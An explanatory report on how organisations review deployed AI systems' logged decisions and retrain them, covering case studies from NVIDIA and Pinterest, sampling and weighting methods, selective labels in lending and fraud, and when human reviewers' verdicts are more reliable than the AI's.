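# Human review of AI decisions after deployment: whether it improves the system, and when operators' feedback is reliable

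## How human review after deployment is meant to improve an AI system

In post-deployment review, people use an AI system's logs to judge decisions it has already made. Organisations review support assistants, fraud classifiers, content filters and clinical prediction models this way. The reviewers are usually operators, meaning people who work with the system as part of their job, such as support agents, clinicians or fraud investigators. Some organisations also collect reactions from users, meaning members of the public who have no duty to judge the system. The organisation then uses what it has learned to change the system, most often by retraining, which means updating the model's parameters with data gathered since deployment.

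### From a wrong answer to a changed model

An employee of the chip company NVIDIA asked its internal assistant, NVInfo AI, "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" The assistant serves more than 30,000 staff. It first uses a router, a language model that sends each question to one of seven specialised modules. The router sent this question to the module for holiday calendars, but the answer was in the module for company policies. The assistant replied that it did not have enough information, and the employee clicked the thumbs-down button.

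*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed. The system had stored the question, the reply, the chosen module and the search results behind the answer. Over three months the team collected 729 thumbs-ups and 495 thumbs-downs, and it traced 26 of the thumbs-downs to the router. To build a training set, the team had a second language model search for misrouted questions. That model flagged 140, but only 32 had actually been misrouted. The team added 32 corrected cases to 729 existing ones, removed duplicates, and divided the remaining 685 between training and testing. It then trained a smaller model to do the routing. With the new router, the vacation question reached the policies module and the assistant answered from the Canadian vacation policy.

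Despite the repaired example, the new router was no more accurate overall than the old one, and both chose the right module 96% of the time. The new router was smaller and faster, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and took 0.08 seconds per question instead of 0.26. The examples did teach the small model its task, since it scored 14% without them, but only a small part of them were corrections. Of the 495 thumbs-downs, 453 had causes other than routing or the rewording of questions, so no change to the router could have removed them.

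### The seven steps

Other review loops follow much the same sequence, although some organisations merge or repeat steps.

1. Log. The system records each decision with enough context for someone to judge it later. Pinterest uses a model to decide which items of doubtful quality need a human reviewer, and Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, describe a log that holds the model version, its score, the threshold in force and the way in which each item got its label.
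2. Select. Reviewers can rarely read everything, so the organisation picks some of the logged decisions. NVIDIA's team began with those that had drawn a thumbs-down.
3. Review. A person examines the case and gives a verdict: right, wrong, or what the decision should have been.
4. Label. The team turns the verdict into a label, the answer that training or testing will treat as correct. This step stands apart because a verdict can be mistaken or incomplete. The thumbs-down on the vacation question did not identify the router as the culprit. In the procedure of *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), which presents a computer-vision model, a disagreement between model and label only starts an investigation, and developers alter the label only if a review finds it defective.
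5. Retrain. The team updates the model on the new labels, often mixed with older data.
6. Test. The team compares the updated model with the current one on cases that it has kept out of training. The developers of *WeVisOne-VL* reserve a fixed set for this purpose.
7. Release. The new model replaces the old. Shukla and colleagues advise giving it to a small group first and keeping a way back to the previous version.

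### Review that corrects and review that teaches

People also check AI decisions for reasons other than teaching the system. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report fixes one patient's record. A claims manager who must approve every rejection before the customer receives it decides which rejections take effect. Neither act changes the model, so it will treat the next similar case the same way.

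*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone intervenes on single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches many decisions and then recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system to prevent future harm. Whether review improves an AI system depends only on systemic oversight. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it criticises the phrase "human in the loop". It says a real loop exists where people's feedback improves the machine, whereas a deployed system merely applies what it learned in earlier training. A radiologist's correction of a single output can serve both kinds of oversight if the organisation stores it and later trains the system on it.

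*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a study that used AI to extract data from scientific papers, points out that the work of inspecting every output grows in proportion to the number of outputs. Reviewers in the study made 959 sign-off decisions, of which 627 were "modify" or "reject". The review also showed that the coding scheme did not record whether a heat value was estimated in the paper or copied from elsewhere. Fixing the scheme improved every later record of that kind, which correcting records one at a time could not have done.

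### What review can change

Retraining is the most familiar of three ways review can improve a system. It suits errors that the model could avoid if it were trained on better examples.

A team can instead leave the model as it is and fix what surrounds it, such as its knowledge base, rules and thresholds. The faulty coding scheme was one such problem. At Pinterest, Gao and colleagues sort missed items by cause: a badly calibrated score, a failure to recognize what the image shows, or an ambiguous policy. A badly calibrated score may need a new threshold, and an ambiguous policy needs rewriting. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Airbnb's customer-support system, in which support agents flag knowledge that the assistant lacked. *Learning on the Job* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents whose parameters stay frozen. After each task the agent receives feedback,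 which can be as simple as a single bit for success or failure, and a memory keeps what is useful for later tasks.

Review can also reveal a fault serious enough that the organisation withdraws the model or rolls it back to an earlier version. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a sepsis model that was temporarily shut down in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, after changes in patients and symptoms raised its alerts by 43%. Counting alerts is enough to detect a jump that large, but reading individual cases matters more when the number of alerts stays steady and their accuracy falls.

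Newly retrained models need this safeguard too, because retraining sometimes makes a model worse. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy that tried out each retrained model before full release and reverted to the previous one if the new model did badly. They predicted that this policy would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but it did. When one retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, dropping the trial, and with it the possibility of rollback, gave a better net result on 11 of 13 data streams.

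### Why not leave the model alone?

The main reason is drift, which is change over time in the cases a system receives or in their correct answers. Sadeghian and colleagues write X for the features of a case and Y for its correct answer. Drift can change P(X), the mix of cases, or P(Y | X), which relates a given case to its correct answer. If NVIDIA opened offices in a new country, its assistant would receive questions that had previously been rare. If the company moved its vacation rules to a different module, familiar questions about vacation would need to be routed differently.

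*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives medical examples. A hospital replaces its record-keeping software, and the same information arrives in a new format. Wealthier people move into the district and bring different patterns of disease. A celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, and many more patients come to ask about it.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, measured the effect of retraining in a simulation on about 409,000 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. Their model predicted at triage which children the hospital would admit. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen admitted child above a randomly chosen child who went home (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Between 2019 and 2024, an unchanged model fell from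 0.852 to 0.799, while one retrained every week fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. The practical difference was larger, because the unchanged model's average error in forecasting daily bed demand rose from 2.73 beds to 10.6, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day, while the weekly model's error fell to under two beds.

Retraining does not always keep performance steady. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), an unchanged fraud classifier's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over successive periods. F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Retrained versions scored higher in every period, but their scores also fell.

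Drift is common but not certain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 pairings of model and dataset, but warns against reading that figure as a forecast for any particular tool. It also recommends finding the cause of a decline before retraining. Sadeghian and colleagues explain that a broken data feed can look the same as drift when software tracks only the error rate. Retraining on that feed would fit the model to a fault that someone should repair instead.

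Some errors have been present since launch rather than caused by later changes in the world. The NVIDIA team, for example, attributed its misrouted questions to rare types of question that its data covered poorly.

### Random and systematic label errors

A label error is a label that differs from the true answer. Its effect on retraining depends heavily on whether it follows a pattern.

Random error does not depend on the case, so it tends to average out over many cases. For example, a reviewer of routing decisions may occasionally click the wrong module by accident. These slips happen on every kind of question and are not biased toward any module.

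Systematic error recurs on the same kind of case. If reviewers believe vacation questions belong with the holiday calendars, they will give every vacation question the same wrong label, and collecting more verdicts from them would only repeat the error.

*Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) explains the difference by how neural networks learn. Training adjusts the network's parameters after each small batch of examples. Adjustments from random wrong labels go in different directions and largely cancel out, while those from correct labels add up. If one type of input is consistently given the same wrong label, those adjustments also add up, so the network can learn the error. Such consistent errors can come from the model itself. If its errors enter the labels for its next retraining, each update may reinforce them, which is called error amplification.

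### What would show that review helped

A model that now answers the vacation question correctly has not necessarily improved overall, since the same update may have made other answers worse. The basic test compares the retrained model with the unchanged one on independently checked cases, meaning cases whose correct answers come from neither the model nor the verdicts used in retraining. Otherwise, a reviewer's mistaken belief would appear in both the training data and the test set. NVIDIA's test set does not meet this standard, because the team drew it from the same pool of feedback as the training set.

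*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists the lack of trusted correct answers to test against as one barrier to monitoring, and it finds too little research on feedback loops between people and AI.

New data alone can improve a model, even without human review. The Perth model outperformed its static version using labels from hospital admission records, and no reviewer judged its predictions. To show that human review helped, a model retrained on reviewers' feedback must therefore beat both the unchanged model and a model retrained on the same amount of other data.

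The Pinterest study nearly makes both comparisons. Gao and colleagues replayed six months of production data, updating the model each month with a batch of 50,000 examples and testing it on the next month's data. They measured how many truly low-quality items the model would miss if the lowest-scoring half of items skipped human review.

| Model | Low-quality items missed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21.69% |
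| Retrained on randomly chosen feedback | 17.73% |
| Retrained on curated feedback | 13.29% |

Slightly less than half of the total improvement came from retraining on any fresh feedback, and the rest came from choosing the examples carefully. The labels for both retrained models came from the same source, so the experiment measures the value of good selection but not what human review adds over a cheaper source of labels.

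### Must the new data be good?

A common claim is that learning from new data helps only when the data is of high quality. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which presents an AI agent that retrains small language models in production, reports a supporting case. One carefully built training set brought a model to 99.3% accuracy, but further data made the model worse, and the agent went back to the earlier version. The model had almost no room left to improve at 99.3%, so the case is weak evidence about models that have more. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) also lists good labels as a requirement for retraining.

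In a separate Pinterest test on the final month, the share of missed items was 71.92% after retraining on the model's apparent errors, compared with 15.56% after retraining on randomly chosen feedback. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to distorted labels. But the batch was also an unusual selection of cases, and retraining on unrepresentative cases can make a model worse even if every label is correct. The claim about quality therefore covers both the accuracy of the labels and the choice of cases, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

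The opposing view is that a large volume of data makes up for errors in it. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled pictures, and added randomly mislabelled examples until half of all the labels were wrong. Accuracy rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.8%, which they attribute to the extra computation in their design. On a subset with 100 of the 1,000 categories, the same treatment cut accuracy from 64.5% to 45.9%. The drop was larger for image generators, one of which went from producing the requested kind of picture 94% of the time to 41% after training on data with half the labels wrong.

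These experiments kept all the correct labels and added wrong ones, and the errors were random. An organisation that retrains on its operators' verdicts cannot count on having plenty of correct labels or on the errors being random. NVIDIA's team had only 32 corrections, and reviewers trained from the same manual may well repeat its mistakes.

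## Choosing which logged decisions people review

Checking a decision can take far longer than making it. In card-fraud detection, an investigator phones the cardholder to ask whether a payment was genuine. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) studied online payments by European cardholders. One dataset held more than 54 million payments from ten months, or about 180,000 a day, but they assumed investigators could check only 100 cards a day.

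Cost limits how many decisions people can review, and so does the strain on reviewers. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) points out that content moderators see graphic material that can affect their well-being. Platforms reduce the work by grouping near-identical posts. Even so, most organisations can review only a fraction of their AI's decisions, and how they choose that fraction determines which errors they can learn about.

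### Five ways to choose

A random audit draws cases by chance, regardless of the AI's confidence or whether anyone complained. It shows how often the AI is wrong overall, and it can turn up kinds of error nobody thought to look for. But it finds few errors per hour of work. About 0.2% of the payments in the fraud study were fraudulent, so 1,000 payments drawn at random would contain about two frauds. A small audit can easily miss a rare but serious error.

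Reviewing the decisions with the lowest model confidence finds errors faster if confidence is a good guide to correctness. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge eight times whether each chatbot response to a harmful request was safe. They used the share of "safe" votes as the confidence score. Across 7,040 responses, the score averaged 0.83 for responses people considered safe and 0.05 for those they considered unsafe. Reviewing low scores would therefore catch most unsafe responses. It would miss any unsafe responses that the model confidently called safe, and these errors may share a cause, such as a type of case missing from the training data.

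Alerts come from rules or models that detect signs of trouble. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a rule that assigns a high fraud score when someone uses a card on two continents within an hour. Investigators write these rules, which catch only the tricks they have already discovered. Reviewing alerts therefore works well for stopping known kinds of fraud, but reviewers learn little from it about new ones.

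Complaints and appeals can add information that the log lacks. A cardholder, for example, knows whether they made a purchase. But people complain only if they notice an error and have a reason to report it. An applicant who wrongly receives a loan has no reason to appeal, and most users never react to an AI's answer. Silence can also produce wrong labels. The fraud system counts a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period, so if both the classifier and the cardholder miss a fraud, it enters the training data as a genuine payment.

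Diversity sampling groups similar decisions and takes some from every group, so reviewers see unusual cases that a small random sample might miss. But it leaves fewer reviews for common groups, so reviewers learn less about them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) measured a similar drawback when it estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a benchmark from 200 checked answers, grouped by the model's confidence. The estimates were typically off by 4.56 percentage points when every group received the same number of checks, and by 2.46 when larger groups received proportionally more.

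### Estimating the error rate from a mixed sample

Reviewers find errors with less effort in targeted samples, but those samples give a misleading estimate of how common errors are, so many organisations also need a random audit. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and flags 500 of them. Reviewers check all 500 and find 200 wrong (40%). They also check a random sample of 475 of the 9,500 unflagged decisions and find 19 wrong (4%).

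| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 475 | 19 | 20 | 380 |
| Total | 10,000 | 975 | 219 | | 580 |

Each unflagged decision had a 1 in 20 chance of review, so each error found in the audit represents about 20 errors among all the unflagged decisions. The 19 errors therefore represent about 380, and adding the 200 errors found in the flagged cases gives an estimated total of 580, or an error rate of 5.8%. Reviewing only the flagged cases would have missed almost two-thirds of that total. Pooling all 975 reviews without weights would overestimate the error rate at 22% (219 errors in 975 reviews).

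The estimate is still uncertain because it depends heavily on 19 cases. A 95% confidence interval for the overall error rate runs from roughly 4% to 8%, and a larger audit would narrow it.

The calculation is an example of inverse-probability weighting, which divides each reviewed error by the chance that its case had of being reviewed:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ (eᵢ / pᵢ)

Here N is the number of decisions, the sum runs over the reviewed cases, eᵢ is 1 if decision i was wrong and 0 if it was right, and pᵢ is the probability that decision i would be reviewed. A wrong decision enters the sum with probability pᵢ and then counts as 1/pᵢ errors, so on average it counts as one error, however likely it was to be reviewed. This holds only if every decision had some chance of review.

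The system must log pᵢ when it selects the case, because the team may be unable to work it out later from the verdicts alone. If the team raises the audit rate from 5% to 10% halfway through a month, an error found in the first half counts as 20 and one found in the second half counts as 10. A retrained model may also flag different cases, which changes their chance of review.

The same example shows how much risk remains after the flagged cases have been corrected. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among unreviewed answers:

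remaining error rate = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of answers reviewed)

Reviewing the flagged cases, which were 5% of the decisions, caught 200 of an estimated 580 errors, or 34%. The formula gives a remaining error rate of 4%, which matches the estimated 380 errors among the 9,500 unflagged decisions. Better flagging would lower the remaining error rate without extra reviews. But to calculate that rate, the team needs to know the overall error rate, which it can't determine from flagged cases alone.

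### Using the audit to adjust the review

A random audit can also show how many cases need targeted review. Gibbs and colleagues propose a method in which people review every decision below a confidence threshold and a random sample of the rest. The organisation sets a target, such as letting no more than 10% of the AI's errors go unreviewed, and the method adjusts the threshold after each error a reviewer finds.

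An error found in a spot check raises the threshold, so that more decisions go to review, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. The rise is much larger than the fall because an error in a spot check represents many that nobody saw. With a target of 10% and spot checks on 1 decision in 20, it is 170 times as large.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors escaping review approaches the target as errors accumulate, even if the confidence scores are poor. Poor scores only mean people must review more. On the 7,040 chatbot responses, the share of errors that escaped stayed close to the target. The guarantee is weaker when errors are rare, and it assumes that the reviewer is always right.

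Accurate predictions can make a random audit more precise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends having a model predict the verdict on every case, then using human verdicts on a random sample to correct the predictions' average error. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the prediction model is wrong, as long as the team fixes the review probabilities in advance and draws each case independently.

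### Outcomes that nobody sees

Weighting corrects for unreviewed decisions only if a review could have established the right answer. Sometimes the decision itself prevents this. A lender that refuses an application never sees whether the applicant would have repaid, and a bank that does not investigate a payment may never learn that it was fraudulent.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Judges don't release defendants at random, so a model's accuracy on those released may differ from its accuracy on all defendants. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the more general point that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is meant to improve. A different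 problem arises when the AI's own action alters the outcome, such as when a warning leads a doctor to prevent the predicted illness.

The gap can be large. The German lender Kreditech granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, so researchers could see whether people it would normally have refused repaid their loans. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that this group defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of applicants accepted in the usual way. A lender that tested its model only on accepted applicants would therefore be testing it on borrowers who default less often than applicants as a whole.

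Few lenders want to make loans just to gather labels, so many try to infer whether refused applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that adding these inferred labels to the training data brought only modest gains, and that correcting the model's evaluation to account for refused applicants was more promising. Using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by an estimated 8%.

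Reweighting cannot fill the whole gap either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that some people have no chance of appearing in the labelled data because every decision-maker would refuse them. Their pᵢ in the formula above is zero, and weighting other cases cannot show how they would have behaved.

Decisions may also depend on information that was not recorded. For example, a judge may notice something in court that is not in the file and release only the defendants who seem safe. The jailed defendants may then be riskier than released defendants with identical files. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in this situation the data may support only a range of possible results. To get a single figure, researchers must assume that the recorded information explains who was selected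 and that every type of case had some chance of selection.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved this problem by using differences between decision-makers. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are on record. The algorithm selects those it rates riskiest for jail until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. Researchers can then compare how many defendants failed to return to court under the algorithm's decisions and under the stricter judge's. The comparison is fair only if the judges received similar cases, and it cannot cover defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed.

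### Early and late labels in card fraud

In the fraud detection system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a classifier ranks the day's payments by risk and sends the riskiest to investigators. The investigators return verdicts quickly, but only on the cards used for those payments. Labels for the other payments come later, either when a cardholder disputes a payment or when enough time passes without a dispute.

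Investigators' verdicts are recent, which matters because fraudsters change their methods, but they overrepresent suspicious payments. Late labels cover all payments but may be out of date by the time the model learns from them.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, found that training one classifier on the investigators' verdicts and another on the late labels, then averaging their risk scores, worked better than training a single classifier on all the labels. The 2017 study tested this on more than 75 million payments in all. The table gives its results for the 2014–2015 data, with late labels arriving after seven days. The middle column shows how many of the 100 cards checked each day had been used for fraud.

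| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' verdicts only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Late labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one classifier | 25 | 0.91 |
| Both, in separate classifiers | 37 | 0.94 |
| Every recent payment labelled at once (hypothetical) | 30 | 0.96 |

Pooling the verdicts with the late labels caught no more fraudulent cards than using the late labels alone, because the late labels vastly outnumbered the verdicts. Using separate classifiers gave the verdicts more influence and caught about 50% more fraudulent cards. This approach even outperformed a hypothetical system that had a correct label for every recent payment, because that system learned mostly from ordinary payments and was less precise about the most suspicious ones.

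A classifier trained only on verdicts was good at picking out the riskiest cards, but it had the lowest AUROC, meaning it was the worst at ranking payments as a whole. This may be acceptable for an investigation team that can check only 100 cards, but not for a bank that wants to assess every payment.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct for selection bias in the verdicts with inverse-probability weights. This made the classifier worse: the number of fraudulent cards per 100 fell from 32 to 26. Risky payments were the most likely to be investigated, so they received the smallest weights, and the classifier learned less from the cases it needed to recognise. When the researchers instead drew labelled payments at random from those above €500, the weights did correct the bias. Weights that give a fair estimate of the error rate are therefore not always best for training.

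Investigating a few payments at random would reveal some frauds that the alerts miss. The 2015 study rejected this as unacceptable because investigators would spend time on many payments that might be uninteresting. Each random check would also replace a check on a suspicious card.

Research on tax audits suggests that reviewers can include random checks without missing many more problems. The US Internal Revenue Service uses audits both to catch misreporting and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationally. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson et al., 2022) presents a method of choosing audits that gives an unbiased estimate of the national total and finds misreporting about as well as baseline methods do. Fraud teams have less time to act than tax auditors, so the result may not fully apply to them, but it weakens the case for having no random checks.

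### Separate paths for escalation and audit at Pinterest

PinSieve, Pinterest's system for finding low-quality content, takes items that simpler models cannot settle and scores how likely each is to be low quality. Items at or above a threshold go to human reviewers, and the rest pass automatically. Pinterest then audits a random sample of the items that passed.

The log records the source of each label and the item's probability of audit. Gao and colleagues use those probabilities to estimate the miss rate, the share of all low-quality items that passed automatically. They weight each audited item by the inverse of its probability, so one bad item with a 1 in 1,000 chance of audit would count as 1,000 bad items and could dominate the result. To make the estimate steadier, they cap very large weights, but this can make the estimate too low.

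PinSieve first ran in production alongside the previous system for three weeks without affecting decisions. After Pinterest put it into service, the share of items that passed automatically rose from 20.48% to 41.99%, while the estimated miss rate fell slightly. Reviewers' productivity rose by 25.7%, operating costs fell by 16.2%, and results arrived the same day instead of the next. These gains came from replacing the old system, so they do not show that retraining on later feedback helped.

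The evidence on retraining comes from the replay of past production data, and none of the retrained models handled live traffic. Retraining on curated feedback worked best. The curated batches combined representative, uncertain and recent items, and an automatic check rejected any batch whose share of low-quality items or spread of scores differed too much from normal traffic. When the lowest-scoring 30% of items passed automatically, the average miss rate was 13.00% for the unchanged model, 8.59% after retraining on random feedback and 5.95% after retraining on curated feedback.

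Choosing only uncertain items brought no clear benefit over random selection. In a test on the final month, it had a miss rate of 6.99% when 30% of items passed automatically, compared with 7.57% for random selection. When half the items passed automatically, the rates were 16.00% and 15.56%. The advantage of curated feedback may therefore have depended on balancing uncertain cases with ordinary ones, although one month of data on one type of content is too little to be sure.

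PinSieve's success in production also reduced the supply of labels. About 80% of these items went to reviewers by default under the previous system, but only 58% did under PinSieve. For the remaining 42%, Pinterest depends mainly on its audit to find what the model missed.

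## When a reviewer's verdict is more reliable than the AI's decision

A reviewer who checks an AI's decisions will correct some errors but will also overturn some decisions that were right. On a yes/no task, three rates determine whether the resulting labels are better than the AI's own answers:

- e, the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong
- c, the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects
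- f, the share of the AI's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns

label error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The term e(1 − c) covers the errors the reviewer misses, and (1 − e)f covers the new errors the reviewer adds. If the organisation used the AI's answers as labels, the label error would be e. Review therefore helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

Suppose an AI is wrong 8% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 3% of the AI's correct decisions, 6.0% of the labels are wrong after review. If the reviewer wrongly overturns 6% of them, 8.7% of the labels are wrong, which is worse than with no review. A small change in the rate of wrong overturns matters this much because the AI makes more than 11 correct decisions for every wrong one.

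The formula counts all errors equally. A hospital that would accept several false alarms to find one more cancer needs to calculate the two kinds of error separately.

### Better AI needs better reviewers

As an AI becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more chances to overturn a correct decision. The table shows the break-even point for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors.

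| AI's error rate | Review helps only if f is below |
|---|---|
| 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 8% | 5.2% |
| 4% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

The same reviewer can make labels more accurate for some decisions and less accurate for others. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, 40% of the flagged decisions and 4% of the unflagged ones were wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong decisions (c) and wrongly overturns 5% of correct ones (f) would cut the share of wrong labels among flagged decisions from 40% to 19%, but raise it among unflagged decisions from 4% to 6.4%.

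In a mammography experiment in Strasbourg, four radiologists reviewed first readings that came from either an AI or another radiologist (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*). The first readers were wrong in 446 of 1,760 readings (25%). The reviewers corrected 213 of those errors (c = 48%) and overturned 68 of the 1,314 correct readings (f = 5.2%), which lowered the error rate to 17%. At these rates, review would stop helping once the first reader's error rate fell below about 10%.

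Review raised accuracy from 74.0% to 80.8% when the AI read first, but only from 84.5% to 85.0% when a radiologist did. The radiologists' first readings had fewer errors to correct, but reviewers were also more willing to overturn the AI's errors than a colleague's. The researchers had deliberately included an unusually high proportion of women with cancer, so these rates would differ in ordinary screening.

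*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the gain as 0.46 standard deviations of performance and the loss as 0.54.

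An update covering generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) drew on 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In most of these experiments, people used AI to do a task rather than reviewing its logs afterwards, but the results show that adding a person to a stronger AI often lowers the quality of the answer.

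### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Reviewers usually see the AI's decision before forming their own judgement, which can shift their judgement towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and also automation bias when people give too much weight to a machine's answer.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

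| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is c, and the middle column is 1 − f. With these figures, the break-even condition implies that inexperienced radiologists would have improved on the AI's ratings only if it was wrong about half the time, and very experienced ones if it was wrong more than 28% of the time. But neighbouring BI-RADS ratings are easy to confuse, so some of these errors may have been small. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to a real product.

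Dratsch and colleagues compared right with wrong advice but did not test the radiologists without advice. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did so in *Automation bias in action*, with a real AI product and 10 experienced readers from the British screening programme. The readers judged 60 cases alone, then again with the AI six weeks later. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader caught 71% alone and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on these images less often when they had the AI.

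But readers also became better at rejecting the AI's false alarms, correctly clearing 21% of those cases when reading alone and 39% with the AI. Anchoring alone would have made them worse, so seeing the AI's answer does not always bias reviewers towards it. All the readers worked without the AI first, so familiarity with the cases may also have helped.

Experience seems to protect some reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some for which the AI reported false findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false findings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

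People with little training can also resist wrong suggestions to some extent. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), students sorted tweets by the attitude they expressed towards pandemic measures. The group that saw a model's suggested labels accepted 73% of them in the first round and 72% in the second, so these students did not become less critical as they got used to the model. They often corrected a typical mistake, in which the model mislabelled a joke about a nightclub's new door lock as a comment on government policy.

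A simple remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends for radiology. This is easier in post-deployment review than in live work, because the AI has already acted and nobody is waiting for the result. However, it takes longer than checking a displayed answer, and someone must settle the disagreements.

Another approach is to show reviewers arguments for both possible answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. This half did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but not better overall. A method that helps people catch more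 wrong answers can therefore fail to improve the labels if they also reject more correct ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have the AI explain its answer. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. Both can be true, since a persuasive explanation helps when the AI is right but does harm when it is wrong.

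### Knowing how the case turned out

People who review a decision months later often know what happened next. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested how this knowledge affects reviewers' verdicts. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, identical except for the severity of the harm. They asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the second version made a temporary injury permanent, and rose by 28 points when it made a permanent injury temporary.

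This effect, called outcome bias, still occurs. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues asked 62 supervisors in the Netherlands to grade trainee doctors' reasoning. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. Supervisors gave such reasoning an average grade of 6.26 when the patients recovered and 5.25 when they came to harm. The pass mark was 6, so whether such reasoning passed, on average, depended on the patient's outcome.

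Outcome bias may be weaker when the care was plainly good. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* reports that a bad outcome lowered the ratings given by 191 participants, mostly emergency physicians, in three of four cases. The exception was the case in which the researchers had designed the care to be excellent.

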